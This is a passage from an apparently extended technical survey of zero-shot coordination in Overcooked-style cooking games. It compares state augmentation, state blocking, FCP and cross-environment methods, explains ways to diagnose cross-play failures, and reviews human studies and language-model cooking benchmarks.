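| Weak skill | Training was unstable or settled on a poor routine | A cook never learned to fetch dishes | Better training, even with the same partner |
| Poor state coverage | The partner's habits lead to a state that the policy has not practised | The partner leaves a dish on a counter, and the policy freezes | Practice from more states |
| Clashing conventions | Each policy's choice would work with its own copy, but the two choices do not fit together | Each cook waits for the other to bring the dish | A way to reach agreement during the episode, or a plan that needs none |

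### A failure that only looks like miscoordination

The researchers illustrate poor coverage with the Button Game, which has two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons, which lights one of $2N$ bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and guesses which animal Alice saw. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

The buttons and bulbs are numbered from 0. If Alice presses button $a$, bulb $2a$ lights up for a cat and bulb $2a + 1$ for a dog. Whichever button she presses, an even-numbered bulb means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb means a dog, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

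The researchers trained ten pairs of Alice and Bob separately with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The pairs did well in self-play, but players from different pairs failed when matched with each other. Suppose one Alice always presses button 0, so her Bob learns only about bulbs 0 and 1. If another Alice presses button 3, bulb 6 or 7 lights up, and the first Bob can only guess. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. That Bob saw every bulb during training and earned a perfect score with every Alice.

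A small change to the wiring would make this a true conflict between conventions. Suppose there are only two buttons, and each always lights its own bulb, regardless of the pet. Alice has to use one button for cats and the other for dogs, and separate training runs may produce opposite codes. Bob has seen both bulbs light up in training, so neither signal is unfamiliar, but he misreads every Alice who uses the opposite code from the one he learned.

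The average cross-play score could be near zero in both games, because Bob guesses in the first, while in the second half of the pairs are always right and half are always wrong. Only the remedy distinguishes the games, since practice with a random Alice solves the first but doesn't help in the second, where the button she presses contains no information about the pet.

### Training from states that other pairs produced

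The researchers suspected that Overcooked agents fail for the same reason as the first Bob. They had played with Carroll and colleagues' agents in a public demonstration. Even in Cramped Room, dishes left on several counters could stop an agent from making progress, although it had learned every step of making soup. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept putting down and picking up the same onion.

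To test this idea, they trained ten agents per layout with a method called state augmentation:

1. Create ten policies with different random seeds.
2. Pair the policies with one another and record their games.
3. Save every tenth state from these games in an empty buffer.
4. Train each policy in self-play, starting every episode from a state drawn at random from the buffer.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated policies, and repeat until the cycle has run ten times.

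One 400-step game for each of the 90 ordered pairings of different policies would put 3,600 states in the buffer. The policies get the same total number of training steps as in ordinary self-play. No policy trains with another, so two policies cannot develop a convention by practising together.

The table gives mean self-play return, mean cross-play return and the gap between them. The last column divides the augmented agents' gap by their self-play return:

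| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | With state augmentation | Share still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 / 2 | 259 / 255 / 4 | 2% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 / 0 | 277 / 276 / 1 | Under 1% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 / 61 | 200 / 193 / 8 | 4% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 / 104 | 184 / 140 / 44 | 24% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 / 118 | 269 / 198 / 71 | 26% |

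Cross-play returns more than doubled in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. In Forced Coordination, some ordinary pairs had averaged less than one delivery per episode, and augmentation removed almost all of the gap. No augmented pair failed completely in any of these three layouts. Since the researchers changed only where practice episodes began, many of the original failures must have been avoidable without practice with other partners.

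### How far the coverage explanation goes

The researchers conclude that Overcooked mainly tests state coverage and is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. The Forced Coordination results support this well, because augmentation removed 87% of the gap. It removed only 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, where agents with a new partner still lose about a quarter of their self-play return. Coverage may be the largest single cause there, but the experiment leaves much of the gap unexplained.

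Unequal skill could account for part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring. Ordinary agents all earned about 200 to 220 in self-play. After augmentation, about half still earned that much, while some found faster routines worth about 300. Suppose that five policies earn 300 in self-play, five earn 210, and each cross-play pair earns what its slower member earns in self-play. The average return is then 255 in self-play and 230 in cross-play, a gap of 25 points without any incompatible conventions or unfamiliar states.

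The buffer may also have missed important states. It keeps only one state in ten. The researchers note that Counter Circuit is larger than the other kitchens, so a new partner can lead an agent into more situations there. Clashing conventions are the other obvious explanation for the drop.

A more basic problem is that the buffer contains states from other policies' games, which carry traces of those policies' conventions. The direction a cook faces suggests which way it is walking round the ring, and an onion on the central counter suggests that someone is passing onions. A clockwise policy that starts in the middle of an anticlockwise game can practise finishing it anticlockwise. The method may therefore teach a policy to follow several conventions as well as to cope with unfamiliar states. All ten policies also train from the same buffer, which could push them towards similar habits, and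 the cross-play test pairs these same ten policies with each other.

A cleaner test would be to train two groups of ten policies, each with its own buffer, and pair policies only across groups. If the cross-play returns stayed near 140 in Counter Circuit and 198 in Coordination Ring, the shared buffer could not explain the improvement.

### Do separately trained agents really disagree?

*OvercookedV2* suggests that most of the original layouts offer few alternative conventions. If so, separately trained agents should usually choose similar actions in the same situation. Zhang and colleagues found clear exceptions among the partners they trained for CECP. For example, the agents split over which way to carry an onion round Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, they also differed when standing just below the right-hand pot, facing left and holding an onion. Some tended to keep walking left,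 while others tended to turn up towards the pot or interact with it. This comparison fixes only one cook's position, facing and held item, so other differences, such as whether the pot had room, could explain part of the split.

Their disagreement scores for whole populations use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For eight agents in state $s$, it is

$$H\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\big) - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} H\big(\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

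where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the agents' action probabilities and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If four always go left and four always go right, each agent is fully predictable but the average is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the divergence equals the entropy of a coin toss.

FCP's partners are the best match for the agents in *OvercookedV2*, because they are also ordinary self-play agents. Their disagreement in each layout lines up with the gaps:

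| Layout | Disagreement among FCP's partners | Ordinary gap | Gap after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.242 | 0 | 1 |
| Cramped Room | 0.261 | 2 | 4 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.281 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.377 | 104 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.384 | 118 | 71 |

The layouts rank in the same order in all three columns. This fits the idea that the remaining gaps come from conventions, but the evidence is weak because there are only five layouts, the two studies trained different agents, and the layouts rank differently for the other populations that Zhang and colleagues measured. Much of the disagreement is also harmless. Disagreement in Cramped Room is about two thirds as high as in Coordination Ring, yet new partners there lose almost nothing.

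The choice of states also makes the figures harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues collected states from every agent's self-play games and computed what all eight agents would do in each one. Many of these states were therefore new to some of the agents. If two agents disagree in a state that one of them has never practised, the cause may be that the state is unfamiliar rather than that their conventions are incompatible. Counting only the states that both agents reach in self-play would avoid this problem.

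Conventions about roles make the two causes even harder to tell apart. According to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, the original layouts have one ingredient and one recipe, so the only uncertainty about the partner is spatial. But the tests with scripted partners in *PopGen* show that agents can also clash over who does which job. The self-play agents failed with a partner that never touched an onion, but served about 5.6 soups per episode with one that loaded and started the pot.

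These agents had a useful skill and a workable convention, but only for half of the job. A cook that always leaves the onions to its partner gets no practice in loading the pot, so the convention creates a gap in its training coverage and perhaps a missing skill.

### Why varied starts raised returns in one study but not another

Varied starts did not raise validation reward in the 2021 unit-test study by Knott and colleagues. The two studies look contradictory until we compare what they did:

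| | Knott and colleagues | *OvercookedV2* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the starts | Recorded games between people | Games between the policies in training, recorded afresh in each of ten rounds |
| Training partner | Behaviour clones or planning programs | The policy's own copy |
| Partners in the return test | 20 held-out clones and planners | The other nine policies |
| Effect on return | Level or lower | Cross-play rose in three of five layouts |
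| Separate test of odd situations | Unit-test scores rose in nearly every comparison | None |

The most important difference is probably where the starting states in the buffer come from. In *OvercookedV2*, they come from the pairings that the researchers later test, so practice concentrates on the situations in which those pairs struggle. Knott and colleagues used states from games between two people, which may contain quite different situations from games between an agent and a clone. Before their experiment, they warned that human starts might make an agent robust to the wrong states.

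The training partner affects how much an agent gains from extra starting states. An agent that trains with a clone or a planner already has to deal with someone else's habits, so extra starting states may help it less than they would in self-play. Similarly, in *OvercookedV2*, augmentation did not help in the two layouts where cross-play was already almost as good as self-play.

The scores also respond to different improvements. Average cross-play return rises sharply when pairs that used to earn nothing begin to serve soup. Rare situations barely affect validation reward, and training on them may leave less time to practise the usual routine, so unit-test scores can improve while ordinary returns fall.

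On this reading, agents in both studies improved in the kinds of situations they had practised, but only one study's return test included enough of those situations for the gain to show. The studies also used different kitchens, networks and training lengths, so this explanation remains untested.

A two-by-two experiment could test whether the buffer is the main reason for the difference. Researchers would train agents with either clones or copies of themselves, starting from states in either human games or games with the intended kind of test partner. All four groups would then take the unit tests and play with held-out partners. The buffer would be the main reason if clone-trained agents earned higher returns with starts from the test partners' games but not with starts from human games.

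### A game in which coverage is not enough

OvercookedV2, the paper that introduced state augmentation, also presents a replacement game of the same name. Each cook sees only nearby cells, up to two away in the experiments. The cooks have to follow a recipe, which may change after each correct delivery and appears on an indicator that only a nearby cook can see. They start in random positions, which rules out open-loop play.

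A correct soup earns 20 points, as before, but a wrong one loses 20. A cook with access to everything could otherwise ignore its partner and alternate between the two possible recipes, but with the penalty that plan earns nothing on average.

The limited view alone does little to make coordination harder. In the original kitchens, self-play agents with a limited view and a memory did about as well as earlier agents that could see everything. The difficulty comes from information that one cook has and the other needs. Three kinds of kitchen create this problem in different ways:

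- In **Grounded Coordination**, one cook sees the recipe and the other makes the soup. The first cook can pay a small penalty to press a button that displays the recipe.
- In **Test-Time Protocol Formation**, there is no button, but the cooks receive a signal after a correct delivery. They can use it to work out a code during the episode.
- In **Demo Cook**, there is neither a button nor a signal. The cook that knows the recipe has to show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

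Self-play agents avoid the penalty for pressing the button by inventing a code, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. A new partner does not know the code, and in mixed pairs some agents stopped altogether or repeatedly delivered the wrong soup.

They compared ordinary self-play and state augmentation with FCP and Other-Play. Other-Play swaps the two ingredients at random in what each agent sees during training, so a code tied to one ingredient stops working. Each cell gives the mean cross-play return, with the SP–XP gap in brackets:

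| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 (210) | −17 (176) | 4 (116) | 46 (22) |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 (175) | −16 (183) | −9 (131) | 6 (79) |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 (220) | −55 (230) | −3 (131) | 6 (25) |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 (220) | −12 (142) | −11 (193) | 23 (68) |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 (138) | 112 (54) | 47 (96) | 1 (25) |
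| Demo Cook, wide | 40 (140) | 60 (138) | 62 (104) | 13 (31) |

State augmentation made a large difference only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where it tripled the cross-play return. In the first four rows, agents trained with it still had negative returns, so two cooks that did nothing would have done better. FCP has the smallest gaps mainly because its self-play returns are also low, between 22 and 95. The researchers suggest that FCP might do better with more than the eight partners it had. They also note that an FCP agent never trains with a copy of itself, so even its self-play score comes from an unfamiliar pairing.

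The rules of these games support the researchers' explanation that conventions cause the remaining gaps. A signal on a counter can mean either recipe, and seeing more counters does not reveal which meaning a stranger has chosen. The experiment is less conclusive because the agents' memory is empty at the start of every episode. An agent that starts halfway through a recorded game therefore practises without the history that led to that state. When information is hidden, that history can matter as much as the state, so state augmentation may not give full coverage in these kitchens.

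### Practising with partners that avoid certain states

State augmentation changes where an episode begins, but the policy still trains with a copy of itself. State-blocked coordination (SBC), the method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also changes the partner. It trains a second policy with a penalty for approaching chosen states, which forces that policy to find another way to complete the task. For example, if the blocked state has a cook on the left side of a ring-shaped kitchen, the partner may learn to work from the right.

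For a set of blocked states $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$, the partner's reward at each step is

$$\tilde{R}_t = R_t - \alpha \sum_{\tilde{s} \in \tilde{\mathcal{S}}} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The penalty grows as the next state $s_{t+1}$ gets closer to a blocked one. Training then repeats four steps:

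1. Draw one or more states from recorded play and block them.
2. Train the partner policy with its own copy under the penalty. This policy receives the blocked states as part of its input.
3. Train the main agent for the ordinary reward, sometimes with its own copy and sometimes with the partner policy. The main agent does not know which states the partner avoids.
4. Estimate how much each blocked state lowers the partner's expected return.

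Blocking an essential state, such as the one in which a cook picks up a dish, would produce a useless partner. If blocking $\tilde{s}$ lowers the expected return by $\Delta V(\tilde{s})$, the method chooses $\tilde{s}$ to block with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V(\tilde{s})}$. It raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training, so all states are equally likely to be blocked at first, and the choice later favours states that a partner can manage without.

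The researchers trained ten seeds of each method. These are the mean self-play and cross-play returns:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | FCP | SBC | Share that SBC loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 | Under 1% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 498 / 479 | 500 / 493 | 1% |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 | 5% |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 | 17% |
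| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 | 32% |

SBC had the highest cross-play return of the seven methods in every layout except Asymmetric Advantages, where ordinary self-play scored slightly higher. It also had the highest average return with partners from other methods, so its success does not depend on all SBC agents sharing a convention. The researchers gave SBC an advantage by choosing its penalty and number of blocked states separately for each layout, after comparing results there.

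The blocked partners account for much of the improvement. Without them, average cross-play return over the five layouts fell from 279 to 126. This version still used random actions and a prediction of the partner's next move, both borrowed from E3T, and its scores match E3T's in every layout. Removing the agent's copy of itself as a partner lowered the average to 145, so the agent needed both kinds of partner.

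#### What state blocking adds to the diagnosis

SBC loses a smaller share of its return than state augmentation in Coordination Ring, but a larger share in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. This does not show which method is better in which kitchen, because even ordinary self-play performed very differently in the two studies. Its cross-play return in Forced Coordination was 138 in *OvercookedV2* and 10 in the SBC study. The SBC study used 30 million training steps instead of 10 million, and its agents had a memory. Either change, or some other difference in the set-up, could be responsible. The size of a gap therefore depends on the training set-up as well as the kitchen.

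The SBC experiments also included a game in which agents clearly have several conventions to choose from. In Multi-Destination Spread, four agents start in the centre of a five-by-five grid and try to cover four goals. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. The team earns 10 points for each step in which all four goals have an agent, so the return over 100 steps cannot exceed 1,000. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 990 with their own team but 77 in cross-play, and FCP agents averaged 987 and 236. SBC agents averaged 982 and 957.

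An agent that has practised with different assignments can see where the others are going and take a free goal. SBC's high score therefore suggests that practice can overcome even many conventions when everyone's movements are visible. *OvercookedV2* argues on theoretical grounds that if both agents can see the whole state, each can work out the best joint plans from it, and they fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately. After one step, each can often see what the other chose and plan again.

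The exception is a clash that leaves the state unchanged, as when two cooks keep walking into each other. Policies without memory then need some randomness or a rule about who gives way.

SBC alone cannot separate the effects of state coverage and conventions, because a partner that takes another route brings both new states and a new convention. A useful control would record states from games with the blocked partners and then train an agent in self-play from those states. If this agent did as well as SBC, training on those states would be enough, but if it did much worse, practice with the partners must matter.

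### A diagnostic sequence

The cheapest runs need no new training, so they should come first.

The tester pairs each policy with its own copy, using both seats, and compares the return with a reference score for the kitchen. If the return is low, weak skill is the first problem to fix. A high return rules out weak skill only in the job that the policy usually does. Pairing the policy with a scripted partner that takes over this job shows whether it can also do the other job.

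A tester can compare each mixed pair's score with the two policies' self-play scores. If the pair earns about as much as the weaker policy does with a copy of itself, unequal skill is enough to explain the result. If the pair earns far less, the tester needs to look for another cause.

**Continue failed games with familiar partners.** The tester saves the state at the point where a mixed pair stops making progress, then lets each policy play on from there with its own copy. A policy with a memory first has to process the recorded game up to that point. For policies A and B, the results have these meanings:

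| A with its own copy | B with its own copy | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Recovers | A has poor coverage of this state |
| Recovers | Fails | B has poor coverage of this state |
| Fails | Fails | Both have poor coverage, or nobody can score from this state |
| Recovers | Recovers | Their choices clash, or the pair soon reaches another state that one of them cannot handle |

In the third case, the tester can use a planning program or another pair to check whether the state is playable. In the fourth, the tester lets A and B play on together and repeats the test at later points. If each policy recovers every time with a copy of itself, but A and B never recover together, incompatible conventions are the best explanation.

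The tester finds states that both policies reach in their own self-play games and compares the actions they choose there. Unfamiliarity cannot explain a difference in these states. The difference may be harmless, so the tester also has to check whether the pair loses time or gets stuck after it.

**Retraining with state augmentation** takes the most computing and works best with two groups of policies that have separate buffers. If the gap between groups disappears, the original policies did not need practice with each other's partners to work together. If a gap remains, the tester can enlarge the buffer by saving every state instead of every tenth and recording more games. Shrinkage of the gap as the buffer grows suggests that missing states contributed to it. If the gap stays the same, incompatible conventions are more likely but not certain, because the recorded games may still lack the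 states that matter.

When both cooks can see the whole kitchen, even a complete set of runs may not identify a single cause of the drop. Two cooks that meet head-on in Coordination Ring have clashing conventions, but they also lack practice in getting out of that situation. The two causes are much easier to separate when the recipe is hidden and the cooks use a private code, because a cook can be familiar with every state and still have no way to tell what its partner's signal means.

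## Whether the results hold with people and with language-model agents

Trained policies, clones and planning programs can play thousands of test episodes, but an agent's scores with them matter to a future user only if they predict how it will do with people. Two human studies partly test this. CECP ranked first with both simulated partners and people. CEC had a higher cross-play average than E3T, the self-play method with a half-random partner, but E3T earned more with people.

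### What a human proxy can replace

A clone can reproduce the ordinary habits of the people it imitates, such as their usual routes and the jobs they tend to take, and it learns them from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained their test proxies on five recorded games per layout, and on only three for Forced Coordination. Five games of about 1,200 steps each give about 6,000 steps from at most ten people.

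With so little data, even rare mistakes add up. Suppose that each step carries a 1% chance of taking the clone into a situation that the recordings do not cover. The chance that this happens at least once in 200 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

A changed starting state can put the clone in such a situation from the first step. Knott and colleagues' best clone failed most of their state tests. So when a policy and a proxy do badly from a changed start, the proxy may be the cause. A tester can check this by pairing the proxy with a capable planning program from the same start. If that pair also gets stuck, the low return is weak evidence against the policy.

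Zhang and colleagues' clones are small networks without memory, so they cannot learn an agent's habits during a game as people can. People who played with Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents, for example, learned to get out of the way. Tests with a proxy that has no memory may therefore underestimate how well a rigid agent does with people, and fail to show how much of the adapting the people do.

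Testing with human-like partners is harder in a newly generated kitchen because nobody has recorded people playing there. The tester has to collect new games or use a planning program tuned to human play, which can act in any layout but follows its designers' assumptions about people. Zhang and colleagues used their clones of human players only in the five original layouts, so CECP's success with them is evidence that it can work with human-like partners, but not that it can do so in new layouts.

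### How CEC and CECP scored with people

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* and a paper by Zhang and colleagues report human studies with similar designs. Both teams recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and had each person play in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. People played 200-step rounds with the agents in random order and rated each agent afterwards.

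| | CEC study | CECP study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80, with 40 in each kitchen | 73, assigned to a kitchen at random |
| Methods that had trained in the test kitchen | Self-play, FCP, E3T, fine-tuned CEC | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE |
| Methods that had not | CEC, plus self-play and FCP agents from other kitchens | CEC, CECP |
| Highest mean score | E3T | CECP |
| Best ratings | CEC and fine-tuned CEC | CECP, for adapting, causing little frustration and staying out of the way |

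CEC scored significantly higher with people than FCP did (p < .001), which agrees with the cross-play results. But E3T scored higher than both CEC and fine-tuned CEC, which reverses the cross-play results. The choice of kitchens may explain part of this reversal, because the cross-play average covered five layouts and the human study covered only two.

Another reason the researchers suggest is that CEC agents adapt readily to their partner, so they may go along with a person's poor plan, while E3T agents concentrate on scoring. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the two methods separately with skilled and unskilled players. If this is right, E3T's advantage should be larger with unskilled players.

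CECP's result is more consistent. Its mean return with people was significantly higher than that of every other method in the study, including CEC. Zhang and colleagues also found signs that its model of the partner carries over from trained agents to people. The network predicted people's next moves better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. When the researchers used the network's activations to classify people as early, middle or late in training, those classified as late reported the most experience with Overcooked. The researchers describe this relationship as loose. The link between prediction and score could exist because skilled players' moves are more regular.

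The two studies do not show whether CECP is better than E3T. E3T beat CEC in one study and CECP beat CEC in the other, but the studies used different participants and different training runs, and the CECP study did not include E3T.

### Familiar kitchens and new ones

Both studies used original layouts, where most of the competing methods had trained but CEC and CECP had not. CEC and CECP therefore faced a new kitchen as well as a new partner, which makes CECP's win, and CEC's win over FCP, more impressive.

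It also makes CEC's loss to E3T harder to interpret, because E3T had trained in the test kitchen. Fine-tuned CEC is a partial control, since it had also trained there and still scored below E3T. Unfamiliarity with the kitchen therefore cannot fully explain the loss, unless the fine-tuning was too short, as it lasted only a thirtieth as long as E3T's training.

CEC and CECP had trained on the same walls and floors with the objects in other places, so their handicap was smaller than the word "unseen" suggests. Neither study paired people with these agents in a kitchen whose floor plan was new to the agents, so the human results support generalisation to new arrangements of objects more than to new floor plans.

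The CEC study also paired people with self-play and FCP agents that had each trained in a different kitchen from the one used in the test. As in the simulations, these agents could not cooperate effectively in the new kitchen, and people consistently rated them the most frustrating partners. The human result matters because people might have compensated for a poor partner by doing more of the work. In these two kitchens, an agent that stands still also blocks a narrow passage, so people had to get around it as well as do its share of the work.

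A more complete experiment would have people play with agents from every method in both a familiar and a generated kitchen. It would also need a score for a person cooking alone, because a capable person can make several soups even with a useless partner, and a tester might otherwise credit the agent with them.

### What the return leaves out

The return does not show how a pair divided the work. A lone cook in Cramped Room can serve five soups in 200 steps, for a return of 100, so an agent that does all the work there would get 100 with any person who keeps out of the way. A capable person with an idle agent could get the same return, as could a pair that shares the work inefficiently. The return also does not show who had to adapt. A self-play agent that always walks clockwise can get a good score once its partner gives up and walks clockwise too.

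Records of play can separate some of these cases, especially records of how many onions and dishes each cook carried, how often the cooks collided, and which of them gave way. In the CEC study, CEC agents had the fewest collisions with people on average, and the researchers saw them move out of a player's way even when this lowered the reward. An agent that stays in a corner has no collisions, so the low count is informative because CEC agents also outscored FCP agents.

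Ratings capture some of what the records miss. People in both studies answered seven questions, including whether the agent adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them. CEC ranked highest for adapting, consistency, enjoyment and ability to coordinate, and lowest for frustration. The researchers report a significant difference from E3T only for the fine-tuned version of CEC (p < .01), so the advantage over E3T is less certain for CEC without fine-tuning.

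Answers to the seven rating questions are correlated, so favourable ratings on all seven are not independent findings. The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of questions agree, of about 0.874. If answers to all seven questions vary by the same amount, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between any two. The researchers take this as support for using the ratings alongside reward, but a high alpha shows only that people answered consistently. A person's general impression of an agent, or the score they had just seen, could influence all seven answers.

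Other studies collect opinions differently. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* hides the method's name, balances the order of the agents across people, and asks them to rate on a seven-point scale how strongly they agree that the pair coordinated well as a team. *CooT* (2025) has people rank seven agents that they can tell apart only by hat colour. Ranking separates agents that people might otherwise rate the same, but it does not show whether the top-ranked agent was pleasant to work with. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) adds questions about workload and trust. Someone who finishes with a high score but reports a heavy workload may have spent the game compensating for the agent.

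### How many rounds with people are enough

The number depends on the smallest difference that matters and on how much results vary from person to person. If every person plays one round with each of two methods, the number of people needed is roughly

$$n \approx 7.8\left(\frac{\sigma_d}{d}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the true difference in mean return and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference within each person. This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level. Suppose $\sigma_d$ is 40 points, or two soups. Detecting a difference of one soup then takes about 31 people, while detecting half a soup takes about 125. On that assumption, the 36 or so people per kitchen in the CECP study would be enough to detect a difference of one soup in each kitchen, but usually not half a soup.

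Testing with more people, like running more episodes, does not increase the number of training runs. Zhang and colleagues drew the agent for each round from eight trained copies of the method, so 73 people gave about nine rounds per copy. A tester can reduce this problem by training more copies, using each for a few rounds, and resampling both people and copies when computing the uncertainty.

Longer rounds also reduce noise. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes, partly to make the results less random and partly to see whether agents adapt during a game. But the person also has more time to adapt. An agent that frustrates people for the first minute may look good after four minutes, once they have learned to avoid it, so it helps to report the early and late parts of the game separately.

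Detecting rare failures takes far more rounds than estimating average scores. Even when none of 80 independent rounds fails, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 4.6%. If an agent gets stuck in one round out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

A study with 500 people playing six rounds each is possible. The CECP study paid participants $11 for six rounds and a tutorial, so 500 people would cost about $5,500 at that rate. But this would cover only one method in one kitchen, and six rounds with the same person are not independent, because people repeat their habits.

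A study needs fewer participants if people start rounds in the rare situation itself, such as with every dividing counter full. Thirty people are then enough to estimate how often the agent and a person recover from that situation, though not how often it arises. Starting there also avoids relying on a clone in the states where clones are least reliable.

### Language-model agents in cooking games

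Language-model agents choose actions from a written description or an image of the kitchen, usually without training in the game. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs two copies of the same vision-language model, which reads both images and text, for ten episodes of 50 steps in one small kitchen. The pair earns 2 points each for putting an onion in a pot, fetching a dish and plating the soup, and 10 for serving it, so a complete soup is worth 20. The researchers rescale the score so that random play gets 0 and the best possible play, which serves two soups, gets 100.

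The best model scored 17.1, which is about 7 points per episode if the best possible return is 40. That is less than the 10 points for preparing a single soup. The researchers also tested whether models could predict a cook's next action in recorded human games. The most accurate model was right 40.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. The models date from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

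*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies how two copies of one model, acting at the same time without communicating, tend to choose the same station when given the same information. If both choose independently from the same probabilities over $K$ stations, the chance that they choose different ones is at most $1 - 1/K$, or one half for two stations. The paper's prompt tells each copy to work out a division of labour from the scene and its assigned role, such as chef or assistant. Over six levels with different recipes, teams using this prompt served 1.67 times as many dishes as teams using a plain prompt, compared with 1.41 times for teams using a prompt that predicts the partner's next action. Both cooks used the same model and instructions, so these are self-play scores and do not show that either cook could work with a person who divides the jobs differently.

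Some studies use other partners. *CausalPlan* (2025) pairs language-model agents with several kinds of trained agent and with human clones, but in its tests with trained agents, the language model always plays in the same player position. In *NestRL* (2026), a language model plays five episodes with the same trained partner and receives a summary of the earlier episodes, so the test also measures whether the model learns from its experience with that partner.

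*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range of kitchens, testing five models on 20 maps. Some maps have separate rooms, and eight have counters or floor sections that move during play. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of the orders, compared with 21.3% for a scripted program that knew where every station was. The same model controls both cooks and is told what the other cook is doing at each decision, so the score measures how well one model reads an image and schedules two cooks. Each model also played each map only once per condition, always from the same starting state.

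DuoCook's maps differ in many ways at once, so a lower score on a map with moving floors could come from the movement, the recipe or the distances. VS-Bench and *Theory of Scene* do not change the kitchen or the starting state in a controlled way either. A direct test would run the same model in one kitchen, then in its mirror image, then with one dispenser moved or an onion already in the pot. The comparison needs care because a language model has no single training kitchen, and its training data may include descriptions of the original layouts. Running the test from both Cramped Room and a newly generated kitchen would show whether the model does better in a kitchen that its training data may describe.
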